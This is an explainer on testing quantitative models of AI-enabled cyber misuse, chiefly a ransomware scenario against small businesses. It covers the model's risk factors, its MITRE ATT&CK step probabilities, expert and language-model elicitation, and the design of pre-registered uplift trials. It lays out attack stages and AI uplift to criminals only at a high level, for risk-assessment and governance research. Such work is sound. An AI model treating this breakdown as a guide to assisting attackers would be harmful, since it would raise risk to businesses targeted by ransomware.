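# Validating Quantitative AI Risk Models Against Uplift Studies and Cyber Threat Intelligence

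## What an AI risk model claims and what can serve as ground truth

A quantitative AI risk model links an AI capability to a real-world harm through a series of named steps, each with a number. It usually takes a score on a capability test and produces an estimate of harm over a period, such as the yearly loss from one type of ransomware attack, with a range of uncertainty. The nuclear power and aviation industries have used such calculations for decades. Their application to AI is recent, and few records yet exist of harm traceable to AI, so most of the numbers come from expert judgement. Validating such a model means comparing its predictions with observations made independently of the model and the experts who supplied its numbers.

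### Why a capability threshold does not measure risk

Frontier AI companies mostly manage misuse through capability thresholds. A company tests a new system for a dangerous skill, such as exploiting software flaws, and must add safeguards if the result exceeds a set level. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capability scores as inputs to a risk model, not as its output. A skill is a source of harm (a "hazard" in risk management), but whether harm follows depends on who obtains the system, whom they attack and what defences they meet. For example, a system that writes working exploits changes little for a gang that already buys them cheaply but may change a great deal for a gang that lacks only the exploit, even though the system's test score is the same in both cases.

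Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a company that does not estimate risk cannot say how much its safeguards reduce it. By contrast, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and an engineer can compare a calculated failure rate with that limit. Nobody can compare a score of 55% on a hacking test with such a limit, because the score is not in units of harm.

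SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method for getting from the score to the harm in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, define risk as harm arising from a sequence of events. They multiply how often somebody starts the sequence by the chance that it runs to its end and by the harm that results. For deliberate misuse they split the first term in two, which leaves four risk factors:

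expected yearly harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

The split is useful because AI could affect the two frequency terms differently. Easy assistance may draw in new attackers, while automation may let existing ones work faster. Because the terms are multiplied, opposite errors can cancel. A model with twice the true number of attackers and half the true damage gives the right total, so checking only the total would not expose either mistake.

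### The method, worked through for small-business ransomware

The method has six steps. The cyber report applies it to nine scenarios. Ransomware against small businesses is the best one to follow because it is the only one for which human experts estimated the effect of AI.

The first step is to choose scenarios. Each combines an actor, a target and a vector, meaning the type of attack. SaferAI grades actors on a scale from the American research organisation RAND. The scale runs from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (top-priority operations by the most capable states). Established lists of actors, targets and vectors gave 560 possible combinations. The team favoured attacks with a track record and removed duplicates, unrealistic pairings such as amateurs against defence contractors, and attacks where they expected AI to make a negligible difference.

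| Scenario | Actor | Target | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | OC1 | Financially attractive or data-rich organisations | Deceptive email, diverted invoices |
| Data breach | OC2 | As above | Bought passwords, data theft, extortion |
| Initial access broker | OC2 | As above | Phishing and password-stealing malware, for resale of access |
| Denial of service | OC3 | As above | Flooding a service with traffic |
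| Small-business ransomware | OC3 | Small enterprises | Exploit of an internet-facing application, double extortion |
| Large-business ransomware | OC3 | Large enterprises | As above |
| Small infrastructure | OC4 | Small critical facility | Move from office network to industrial controls, sabotage |
| Large infrastructure | OC4 | Large critical facility | As above |
| Espionage | OC5 | Organisations of interest to states | Malware that changes form, data theft |

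The team left out attacks where they expected little uplift, so the average across the nine cannot serve as an estimate for cybercrime as a whole. They also acknowledge a bias towards historically common attacks, which leaves out anything that only AI makes possible.

The second step is to break down the scenario. The small-business attacker is a group of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources, who rent their ransomware from a larger criminal operator. They break in through an unpatched flaw in an internet-facing application, copy the victim's files, then encrypt the originals and demand payment for the decryption key and for not publishing the copies ("double extortion"). The victims have 75 to 250 employees and revenues of $10 million to $50 million. The team splits the attack's probability of success into parts using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers'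 behaviour into 14 objectives, called "tactics". A tactic stays in the model only if failing at it would defeat the attack and no other step already accounts for that failure. Eleven of the 14 stay, and the model treats each as pass or fail, conditional on the one before. The attacker must pass all eleven to succeed.

The third step estimates a baseline for each risk factor, meaning its value when attackers have no useful AI. The team drew on police and government reports, security vendors' statistics and case studies, mostly from the preceding two or three years, and one outside expert reviewed each scenario's figures. Their baseline estimates for this case were as follows.

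| Risk factor | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Probability of technical success | – | 6.4% | – |
| Ransom paid per success (average, including victims who refuse) | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |

The 6.4% is the product of the success probabilities for each step of the attack. Scouting for victims and preparing tools are treated as certain to succeed. The other probabilities are 60% for getting in, 50% for running code on the victim's machines, 70% for gaining administrator rights, 85% for mapping the network, 65% for spreading through it, 90% for gathering the files, 90% for keeping a channel open to the outside, 85% for sending the files out and 80% for encrypting the originals. Multiplying the most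 likely values in the table gives 2,000 attempts, about 128 successes and a loss of roughly $100 million a year. SaferAI's own total comes instead from the simulation described below.

The team estimated the number of actors, ten, by applying a series of fractions to an assumed total. They assumed 700 affiliates of ransomware operators worldwide and took about 200 of them to be groups of the right size. They then assumed that 40% of these groups attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those use double extortion, and that 29% of those get in through software flaws. Each fraction is based on some source, but the plausible range for the number of actors still runs from 1 to 40.

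The attempts figure has a subtler problem because it depends partly on an assumed success rate. Failed attacks rarely become public, so one of the three calculations behind the figure works backwards from successes. It takes three or four successful attacks per person per year, divides by an assumed success rate of about 10%, and multiplies by ten people to get about 350 attempts. Part of the evidence for those successes is a count of victims per affiliate of LockBit, once the most active ransomware operation, but the same appendix elsewhere defines an affiliate as a whole group. If the LockBit successes belong to groups, the same division gives 30 to 40 attempts per group, below the model's own lower bound. A separate estimate of 150 attempts, based on staffing, does not depend on this reasoning, and the team leaned towards it in settling on 200. Still, attempts and probability of success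 are not known independently here, because what outsiders can count is closer to their product, the number of successful attacks.

In the fourth step, the team chooses key risk indicators, which are measurements of an AI system used to estimate the risk factors. Trials with human participants, red-teaming (experts trying to draw harmful behaviour out of a system) and incident reports could all provide these measurements. Murray and colleagues preferred benchmarks, standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring, because they are cheap and can be run on every new system. They kept two of the two dozen cyber benchmarks they considered. Cybench consists of 40 "capture the flag" exercises, which are puzzles from hacking competitions, and includes the fastest human team's time on each. BountyBench tests whether a system can detect, exploit or patch 40 real vulnerabilities that companies had paid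 people for finding. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which the phishing scenario depends on.

The fifth step is expert elicitation, a structured procedure for collecting numerical estimates and uncertainty ranges. An earlier SaferAI study in 2025 linked one indicator to one risk factor, and the December version extends this to the whole model. Every question has the same form: if this benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could reliably solve (more than nine times in ten), what would the value of this risk factor be for attackers who had the system? The uplift is either the ratio of this value to the baseline or the difference between them.

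SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists and nine accepted. For each combination of risk factor and task, each expert gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lay between the lowest and highest. There were ten factors and five tasks from the relevant benchmark, so each expert gave 50 sets of numbers. The experts then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and estimated again. To save effort, the team did not ask about steps that already succeeded at least 85% of the time in the baseline.

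Repeating this for every scenario would have taken months of specialists' time, so the team used a language model in place of the experts for the other eight. They prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different professionals, including a malware analyst and a threat-intelligence analyst, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

The sixth step combines the estimates by Monte Carlo simulation, which carries uncertainty through a calculation by repeating it with random inputs. The computer picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. After many repetitions, the results form a distribution. Its spread reflects the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly loss but not the normal variation from year to year, so a single bad year outside the range would not prove the average wrong.

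Murray and colleagues ran the cyber models at the baseline and at two AI settings: the best benchmark results of October 2025 (55% on Cybench, 12.5% on BountyBench) and a hypothetical system that solves every task. At the October 2025 setting, estimated loss was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower for large-business ransomware and espionage, partly because the simulated experts gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the averages. These decreases look mostly like a by-product of the procedure. The team calls the results illustrative and warns against reading them as forecasts.

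Even as an illustration, each result assumes that every attacker in the scenario has unrestricted use of an AI system at the stated level and that defenders have not adapted. The models omit safeguards that block misuse, on the grounds that determined attackers can currently get around them, and do not cover improved defences in detail. In the real world, adoption is partial, safeguards are partial, and defenders are also buying AI tools. Any comparison with real-world evidence has to allow for these differences.

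### Checks of agreement

SaferAI checked its numbers in several ways, nearly all of which compare one judgement with another. In one check, the team examined the ranges given by the nine experts. An expert whose best guesses are far from the group average should also give wide ranges, so the team correlated distance with width for each expert. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, which suggests that some experts were far from the group without appearing to know it. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline they were shown, and another gave the same answer for every benchmark task attached to a factor.

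The team also compared the simulated experts with the human ones and found that the two groups agreed closely on probabilities but much less on quantities such as the number of attackers. The team then tested whether the language model was consistent with itself, using two benchmarks that measure similar skills and AI systems with known scores on both. The model's uplift estimates from the two benchmarks were within 3.6 percentage points of each other.

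In one check, the team gave an expert reviewer twelve baseline probabilities for a ransomware scenario, after altering three of them and rewriting the supporting reasons to match. They had raised the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 85% and of gaining administrator rights from 70% to 90%, and cut the chance of gathering the victim's files from 90% to 25%. The reviewer objected to all three. Murray and colleagues conclude that the review process works as planned, at least for cyber.

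The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. It comes from one reviewer, whom the team had warned that some values might be false. He called the first altered value "probably a little high" and proposed 60%, said the second also felt a little high, and rejected the reasoning outright only for the third. The published log gives his comments on the three altered values but not on the nine genuine ones, so a reader cannot tell how often he would have objected to a genuine one. The main limitation is that the test treated the team's original estimates as the right answers, although nobody knew whether they were correct. It therefore showed only that the reviewer could tell the team's estimates from distorted versions of them.

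The same limit applies to every check of this kind. If two estimates each equal the truth plus a shared error plus an individual error, subtracting one from the other cancels both the truth and the shared error. Even a small gap between the estimates therefore gives no information about the shared error. Averaging over more experts does not help, because it shrinks only the individual errors.

The human experts and the language models are likely to share errors, because they started from the same baseline, read the same task descriptions and knew much the same industry literature. The baseline assumes, for instance, that 30% of victims pay the ransom, a figure that the analytics firm Chainalysis and the incident-response firm Coveware both support. A survey by the security company Sophos found that 56% paid and got their data back, though it may have captured only each firm's worst incident.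 If the higher figure were closer to the truth, everyone who started from 30% would share the same error. The cyber report also acknowledges that giving reviewers a finished model may bias their judgement towards it. Checking for agreement is still useful because wide disagreement shows that at least one party is mistaken, but agreement doesn't show that anyone is right.

### What could count as ground truth

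Ground truth here means an observation, made independently of the model and its experts, that can show a prediction to be wrong. Murray and colleagues propose two sources for cyber risk, uplift studies and threat intelligence, which provide data on different parts of the model's equation. An uplift study is an experiment in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without it. Threat intelligence is the data on attackers and attacks that security firms, online platforms, governments and insurers gather in the course of their work.

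| Risk factor | What an uplift study observes | What threat intelligence observes |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | Nothing directly; at most, whether novices become capable | Active groups and some of their affiliates |
| Attempts per actor | Time saved on each task | Detected attempts and claimed victims |
| Probability of success | Success on the steps that researchers can stage safely | Where in an attack defenders caught the intruder |
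| Damage per success | Nothing | Ransom payments and reported recovery costs |

An uplift study comes closer to isolating the effect of AI because the researcher decides who has access to it. Murray and colleagues expect such studies to be the least noisy form of ground truth that a modeller could predict in advance, though they admit that deriving those predictions from a model's output is not always straightforward. However, no one can run a realistic trial of an OC5 espionage operation, and a trial can measure only existing AI systems, while the risk model also covers systems that don't exist yet. If a participant exploits a test server faster with AI, that is evidence about one or two of the eleven steps, but not about whether more criminals will take up cybercrime.

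SaferAI says it plans to pre-register predictions of the effects that cyber uplift studies will find. Pre-registration means depositing dated predictions and an analysis plan before anyone knows the outcome. This stops the modeller from deciding afterwards which prediction counted or which analysis to believe.

Threat intelligence records real attacks on real defences and covers factors that laboratory studies cannot measure. Security firms and large targets such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon might notice if a type of attack became much more frequent or a step in an attack began to succeed more often. But they mainly see attacks that they detect or that attackers boast about, and they often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. AI capability and attack trends also change over the same period, which makes it hard to attribute a change in attacks to any one level of capability.

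SaferAI's models pose a further problem because their baseline already uses threat intelligence. The ransomware figures come from reports by Sophos, Coveware, Chainalysis and similar firms, so comparing the model with those same reports would only confirm that the team had copied the figures correctly. A fair test of the small-business model needs data that the team did not use to build it, either reports from later years or records from a firm whose figures the team never saw.

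## Turning a model's output into a prediction that can fail

Because SaferAI's cyber models assume unrestricted access to AI and unchanged defences, nobody can check their output directly. To get a prediction that an observation could contradict, the modeller has to make six decisions, in this order:

1. which risk factor to test
2. what level of AI capability the prediction depends on
3. what somebody will count, and who will count it
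4. over what period
5. what range of results the model leads one to expect, and with what probabilities
6. which results would count against the model

Murray and colleagues give two examples of evidence that could bear on their models. One is a predicted tenfold rise in damages that never appears in yearly figures. The other is a rise in double-extortion attacks per ransomware group once AI systems "saturate" BountyBench (reliably solve all its tasks). The first example shows why total damages are a poor starting point. The second is closer to a usable prediction but lacks several of the six parts.

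### Why total harm is a poor test

A claim that AI will increase cybercrime tenfold is easier to refute than a claim that it will increase cybercrime "significantly", which is compatible with almost any outcome. If yearly harm figures compiled by a consistent method showed no effect, Murray and colleagues would treat that as significant evidence against the model and would review its estimates and variables. This check can detect very large errors in a model that covers most of the harm in the figures.

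Each of SaferAI's models covers much less than that. Murray and colleagues put ransom payments in the small-business scenario at about $20 million a year, and cite a Chainalysis figure of $813 million worldwide for 2024. If payments in the scenario rose tenfold and nothing else changed, the worldwide total would rise by only 22%. Ordinary fluctuations are larger. In Sophos's surveys, the mean ransom payment rose 2.6 times in one year, and the mean cost of recovery fell by nearly half the following year.

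Even if the scenario's losses could be measured perfectly, errors in the model's individual factors could offset each other and leave the total correct. Suppose AI multiplies the number of actors by 1.2, attempts per actor by 1.5, the probability of success by 1.6 and damage per success by 1.1. The total rises 3.17 times. It also rises 3.17 times if the four uplifts are 2.4, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Applied to the small-business baseline, the second set implies twice as many actors as the first, but a 10% rise in the probability of success instead of 60%.

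| | Baseline | Mostly better attacks | Mostly more attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 24 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 300 | 240 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| Damage per success | $815,000 | $897,000 | $815,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 128 | 369 | 406 |
| Successful attacks per group | 12.8 | 30.7 | 16.9 |
| Yearly loss | $104 million | $330 million | $330 million |

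If a modeller predicted better attacks but the real change was more attackers, the predicted total would still be exactly right. But the advice drawn from the model would be wrong, because making break-ins harder and preventing people from becoming attackers are different tasks, done by different people. The yearly number of successful attacks also hardly distinguishes the two cases, while the number per group does, because it differs between them by a factor of 1.8.

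The error would also affect one of the model's main outputs, the share of the increase that each factor explains. Murray and colleagues calculate these shares from the logarithm of each factor's uplift, which turns the product into a sum. By that method, the number of actors explains 16% of the increase in the "better attacks" case and 76% in the "more attackers" case, and neither share can be checked by measuring the total.

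The factors may also affect one another. Murray and colleagues do not model a link between the probability of success and the number of actors, although they say one could expect more people to try as the odds improve. If that happens, an error in the probability of success also leads to an error in the number of actors, and only measuring the two separately can show where the error started.

### Choosing the risk factor

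A test is most informative where the candidate estimates are far apart. SaferAI has two sets of estimates for small-business ransomware, one from human experts and one from simulated experts. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of actors, were up to 70% lower than the human ones.

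These gaps multiply too. If the simulated estimates for actors, attempts and damage were each 54% below the human ones, the total would be ten times smaller. The human experts always expected a larger increase in total risk, and the actual difference could exceed a factor of ten. The model therefore gives two predictions, one from each set of estimates, and anyone who registers a prediction must say which set it uses.

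Attempts per actor is a good candidate for a test. If the human experts expected 600 attempts a year from each group, an estimate 70% lower would be 180. Against a baseline of 200, the experts would be predicting that attempts triple, while the lower estimate would imply a slight fall. By contrast, if the two estimates of how often attackers break in were 75% and 71%, only a very large trial could tell them apart. A result on attempts would also bear on the other eight scenarios, where SaferAI has only simulated estimates.

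The human experts in the workshop disagreed about how much AI would increase the number of attacks a group attempts. Those who expected a large increase argued that finding flaws and writing exploits take up most of a group's time, and that AI can cut this work drastically. Others doubted that a group would want to attack so much more often, since more attacks attract more attention. The simulated experts' reasons divided along similar lines, most widely at the highest capability levels.

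In SaferAI's staffing calculation, the effect of an AI system depends on what limits the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues assume that half of all attempts fail after one person-day, a quarter fail after five, and a quarter take ten and may succeed. The average is 4.25 person-days, which they round to five, so six people working full time could make six attempts a week. They cut this estimate to three because a group of ten would struggle to manage more. An AI system that halves the technical work would double the original estimate of six, but it would raise the reduced estimate of three only if it also made the group easier to run.

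The probabilities are arguably worth testing too, since the human and simulated experts could make the same error, but the published estimates make this difficult. The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Factor | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI at saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
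| Getting in | 60% | 66% (18–93%) | 77% (25–92%) |
| Running code | 50% | 61% (10–92%) | 60% (23–90%) |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% (18–95%) | 82% (26–95%) |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 70% (45–86%) | 71% (46–89%) |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% (69–93%) | 84% (69–95%) |

Every range in the last column includes the baseline value, so these predictions can hardly fail. If attackers with the best imaginable AI still got in 60% of the time, as they do without it, that result would fall well within the predicted range. The predicted effect is larger for the steps combined. Multiplying the most likely values for the whole attack gives a success rate of 6.4% at the baseline, about 11% with the AI of October 2025 and about 14% at saturation. The effect should therefore be easier to detect in a test that runs several steps in sequence than in a test of one.

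Murray and colleagues suggest putting effort where it would reduce uncertainty most, and they expect this to favour quantities at first, because quantities have no upper limit. But when they measured how much each of the four factors contributes to uncertainty about the total, the contributions were similar, so a successful prediction about attempts would not remove most of the uncertainty about yearly losses.

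### Stating the capability condition

The double-extortion prediction applies "once LLMs saturate BountyBench", so "saturate" needs a definition. The experts' estimates assume that a system that can solve one task can also solve every easier one. Real systems can solve a task and fail an easier one, so Murray and colleagues had to translate actual scores into a position on a scale.

BountyBench has no built-in measure of difficulty, so the team used a language model to help rank 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best result they knew of in October 2025 came from OpenAI's Codex CLI, which solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, with three tries at each. These ranks add up to 113. The team placed the system at task 14 because the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would bring the total to 120, which is more than 113. The experts' estimates therefore assume that Codex CLI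 could solve all of the 14 easiest tasks, although it failed 12 of them.

Small slips in this translation can change the prediction. The human experts gave estimates for only five BountyBench tasks, and the team placed the October 2025 systems at one called "librechat", on the grounds that it ranked 13th. The team's table ranks it 16th, which is above the level of 14. If the table is right, the team should have chosen the third-ranked task, for which the experts would normally have estimated less uplift.

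The same rule makes saturation almost impossible to reach, because a system gets to task 47 only by solving all 47 tasks. A system that missed only the easiest would stop at 46, so a single faulty task could postpone the prediction forever. A better approach would be to choose a threshold in advance, such as 90% of tasks solved on the first try, and apply it separately to the best closed system and the best downloadable one, since Murray and colleagues expect the two to affect attacks differently.

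The condition may already hold. SaferAI's scores for the two benchmarks are a year old, and Murray and colleagues noted at the time that the BountyBench leaderboard lacked results for newer systems. Cybench scores had already risen quickly from May 2024, when GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the tasks. Anyone who wants to register the prediction should first run current systems on both benchmarks. If one of them passed the threshold some months ago, some of the outcome data already exist. The modeller could still test the risk model on those data, but the result would be weaker evidence, because someone who has seen the data can adjust a prediction to fit them.

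### The observable, its baseline and the period

"Attacks per actor" is a ratio, so measuring it requires counting the actors, which in the small-business model are whole groups. Outsiders can often identify the brand of ransomware, but they seldom know which affiliate used it or how many people that affiliate employs. SaferAI expects the increase to be large enough for threat-intelligence firms to see. They may be able to see a rise in the number of attacks, but even the baseline number of groups is very uncertain.

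The uncertainty over what counts as a LockBit affiliate also matters here. The baseline implies about 13 successful attacks per group per year. Murray and colleagues calculate about three a year for each LockBit affiliate. They calculate about six for each affiliate of RansomHub, a more recent operation, assuming it had as many affiliates as LockBit. By those figures, the baseline is two to four times too high if an affiliate is a whole group, and too low if an affiliate is one person. Stating a prediction as a ratio avoids part of this problem, as long as the same firm counts the same thing in the same way before and after.

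The baseline is also old. Murray and colleagues treat this as an advantage, because most of its statistics come from before criminals widely adopted AI. But their definition of the baseline is stricter, requiring that attackers had no AI that could solve even the easiest benchmark task considered. GPT-4o scored 12.5% on Cybench, which is about five tasks, probably easy ones, and some of the baseline data are from 2025. If AI was already helping some attackers, the baseline includes part of its effect, and uplift measured from that baseline will be too small.

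Ransomware has also changed for reasons unrelated to AI. Police disrupted LockBit in February 2024. By one count, the number of active ransomware groups rose from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024. Cl0p, a group once known for double extortion, increasingly steals data without encrypting anything. If other gangs follow Cl0p, double-extortion attacks per group will fall no matter how much AI helps them, and anyone comparing attack rates with 2023 figures would wrongly count the drop as evidence against the model.

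Measuring a new baseline in the year before the test would make the baseline more accurate, but attackers in that year will already have had AI. The prediction must then compare two levels of AI rather than AI with none. The simulated estimates of the number of groups rise by a factor of 1.8 from the original baseline to saturation, but by a factor of only 1.5 from the October 2025 level. The smaller effect is harder to detect, so the test becomes less sensitive.

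The period needs both a start and an end. The word "once" sets neither, so a modeller could keep saying that the effect is still to come. SaferAI's models produce yearly figures and forecast about 12 months ahead, so a natural choice is a 12-month period. It could start a fixed time after a system meets the condition, so that criminals have time to adopt the system. If no system meets the condition by a stated date, the prediction lapses without counting for or against the model.

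### From an uncertain mean to a range for a count

The spread of SaferAI's simulated results reflects only the experts' uncertainty about the yearly mean. The count observed in a single year would vary even if the mean were known exactly.

Suppose the true mean is 128 successful attacks a year. If attacks happen independently, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the mean, here about 11. The count would fall between roughly 109 and 147 in nine years out of ten. Ransomware attacks are unlikely to be independent, because one newly published flaw can expose many firms at once. If they came in clusters of ten, the standard deviation would be about 36 and the range would widen to roughly 69 to 187.

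The two kinds of uncertainty combine by a simple rule:

variance of the count = variance of the mean + average variance around the mean

The simulation provides only the first term on the right. A two-level simulation would provide both by drawing a mean in an outer loop and a year's count in an inner one. Murray and colleagues list this as a possible extension they left out for simplicity.

The missing term matters most when the observer sees few cases. If a security firm handles 5% of the attacks in the example, it should expect about six a year. Even if the attacks are independent, a count from 3 to 11 would be unremarkable. A modeller who used the simulated range without this variation would too often conclude that the model had failed.

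The human experts' distribution for total risk has such a long upper tail that its mean lies above the 75th percentile. The model therefore gives a probability of over 75% that the true average loss is below this headline figure. If a "tenfold" increase is a mean of this sort, an observed fivefold increase may be exactly what the model predicts, so the modeller should register the whole distribution instead of a single number. Murray and colleagues add that their method probably underestimates risk where rare, enormous losses dominate. This is another reason to predict the number of attacks before the total loss, which a single huge loss can determine.

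### Deciding what would count against the model

A disappointing result always has an excuse available, which is that few criminals used the AI. The models assume that all of them do. If only a share *a* of the groups have useful access, and access multiplies their attacks by *u*, the average across all groups rises by

observed uplift = 1 + *a* × (*u* − 1)

If *u* = 3 and one group in five uses AI, the observed uplift is 1.4, the same as if every group used an AI system with an uplift of 1.4. Murray and colleagues say that their method could include a factor for attackers' access to AI, but the current models leave it out. A modeller predicting real attacks has to estimate in advance what share of groups will use AI, because otherwise low adoption can be used to explain away any failed prediction.

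The assumed share also affects whether an unchanged attack count would contradict the prediction. Suppose a firm records 40 double-extortion attacks by groups it can identify in the baseline year, and the model gives *u* = 3. If the modeller expects 30% of groups to use AI, the expected count is 64. With a standard deviation of 15 for the mean, plus Poisson variation, 90% of results should fall between about 36 and 92, so a count of 40 would be consistent with the prediction. If the modeller expects 60% adoption, the expected count is 88. The same calculation with a standard deviation of 20 for the mean gives a range of about 52 to 124, so a count of 40 would contradict the prediction.

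The table sets SaferAI's published statement beside a completed version that uses these invented numbers.

| Part | Published statement | Completed version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk factor | Double-extortion attacks per actor | Successful double-extortion attacks per identified group, from the human experts' estimates |
| Capability condition | AI saturates BountyBench | A named system solves 90% of tasks on the first try |
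| Observable and source | Visible to threat-intelligence groups | One firm's case count for a fixed list of groups, by a fixed definition |
| Period | "Once" the condition holds | 12 months, starting three months after a system meets the condition |
| Distribution | "Substantial increase" | 88 attacks expected, with a 90% range of 52 to 124, against 40 in the baseline year |
| Counts against the model | Not stated | Fewer than 52 attacks, or more than 124 |

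The published statement was an example in a discussion of future work, so its gaps are understandable. Murray and colleagues also publish estimates for each factor at both AI levels, which they could use to calculate the size of the predicted change. The upper limit in the table matters as much as the lower one, because a model that badly underestimates attacks is also wrong. The modeller should also write down what a rival view, such as that AI has no effect, would predict for the same count, so that the result can be compared with both predictions.

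SaferAI warns that its results are not forecasts, which makes it hard to hold the team to any particular number. But Murray and colleagues think their findings can be useful for "relative and directional analysis", and claims about direction can also fail. In their models, successful ransomware attacks rise sharply for small firms as AI improves but only modestly for large firms. If successful attacks on large firms grew faster, that would count against the models whatever the exact figures. The team would still need to say beforehand that it stands by the comparison, because the large-firm estimates come only from simulated experts.

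## Designing and pre-registering an uplift study

An uplift study can test one step of a risk model within weeks, while testing a prediction about real attacks may require a year of attack counts. Most uplift studies are randomised controlled trials (RCTs), which randomly assign participants to get the AI or join the control group. Each group is called an "arm", and the arms should differ in little besides access to the AI. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is hard to maintain in practice, based on interviews with 16 researchers who had run such trials or were running them.

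In one step of SaferAI's small-business ransomware model, for example, the attacker runs code on the victim's machines. The simulated experts expected the AI of October 2025 to raise this step's probability of success from 50% to 61%.

### Two registrations

To check a risk model against a trial, the trial team has to register what it will measure and how it will analyse the results, and the risk modeller has to register the effect size that the model predicts. Murray and colleagues plan to register such forecasts but do not say who should keep them until the results are in.

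| | Trial registration | Forecast registration |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Trial team | Risk modeller |
| Content | Hypothesis, primary outcome, sample size, rules for exclusions, statistical test | Predicted success rate in each arm, with ranges, and the set of expert estimates behind them |
| Deadline | Before recruitment | After the trial registration, before the first session |
| Readers | Anyone, with hazardous details removed | The holder only, until the trial team has fixed its dataset |

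Registering only the trial would let the modeller wait for the result and then choose an interpretation of the model that fits it, which is easy when the experts' ranges are as wide as SaferAI's. Registering only the forecast would let the trial team measure five outcomes and report just the one that agreed with the model, or the one that contradicted it. The trial can also confirm its own hypothesis and still refute the forecast. For example, a 35-point rise with a narrow margin of error would confirm that AI helps but refute a forecast of 11 points.

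The forecast must state whether it predicts a change in percentage points, a ratio of success rates or a change in the odds (successes divided by failures), because people in a trial may not succeed at the rate the model assumes. Suppose the model predicts that AI raises the success rate from 50% to 61%, but only 20% of the control arm completes the task. Adding the model's 11 points puts the AI arm at 31%, multiplying by its ratio of 1.22 gives 24%, and applying the same change in the odds gives 28%. A modeller who has not chosen between these in advance can claim success at any of them. The trial team can help by sharing control results from a pilot, so that the modeller can forecast from a realistic starting point, but the modeller should see nothing from the AI arm.

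The forecast should go to someone with no stake in the model or the trial, such as an independent statistician, or to a registry that can keep an entry private. Staff who know the expected answer can unintentionally bias the result, for instance by helping one arm more readily. But the team has to assume an effect size to decide how many people to recruit, and it can use the smallest effect that would change a decision. Whoever holds the forecast can then check privately whether the planned trial is large enough to distinguish the forecast effect from no effect and, if it isn't, ask for more participants without revealing the figure.

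In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous AI capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point to existing registries in economics (the AEA RCT Registry) and psychology (AsPredicted). A date stamp alone doesn't show that a registration was complete, so *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reserves its "verification" level for studies where an outside party has confirmed that the registration was complete before data collection began.

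### Choosing participants and a task

The participants should resemble the attacker in the scenario as closely as law and budget allow. Researchers can't recruit a real ransomware gang, so they have to use stand-ins and decide which traits to match. For a phishing scenario with amateur attackers (OC1), people without security training are a reasonable choice. The attacker in the ransomware model is an OC3 group of about ten people, so a trial of its steps needs participants who already know how to break into systems, such as the penetration testers whom companies hire to probe their defences. If participants work in teams, the researcher should assign and count teams rather than individuals, so a trial that needs 79 units per arm needs 79 teams per arm.

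"Novice" is too vague to use as a recruitment criterion. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of attack planning that set a maximum level of expertise for each type of weapon (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) and a minimum for every type except nuclear. Biology participants had to have completed at least one college course in a relevant life science but not a biology degree, though they could be working towards one.

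Researchers often recruit participants who are easy to reach. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI company employees may be more technically skilled than many attackers, and that coworkers are more likely to help one another. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no experience of laboratory biology. These employees may still be better than most people at following technical instructions, so their results are weaker evidence about the general public.

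The volunteers at Los Alamos had to insert a gene into bacteria and get them to make proinsulin, a precursor of insulin. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded from this pilot that a task should be safe, resolving, representative, segmented and objective, in that order of importance. A task is "resolving" if few or no people in the control arm can finish it, since a task that everyone can do without AI leaves no room for uplift.

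That advice suits a study looking for any sign of uplift, but it can conflict with a test of a risk model. If the team made the task so hard that the whole control arm failed, it would be testing a situation that SaferAI's model does not describe. The control arm should instead succeed at roughly the model's baseline rate, which the team can check with a pilot.

A suitable task for the example would give each participant limited access to a deliberately vulnerable computer on an isolated network and require them to get a harmless test program to run on it. The researchers should note in the registration that this task covers one of the model's eleven steps. One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed stressed that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied.

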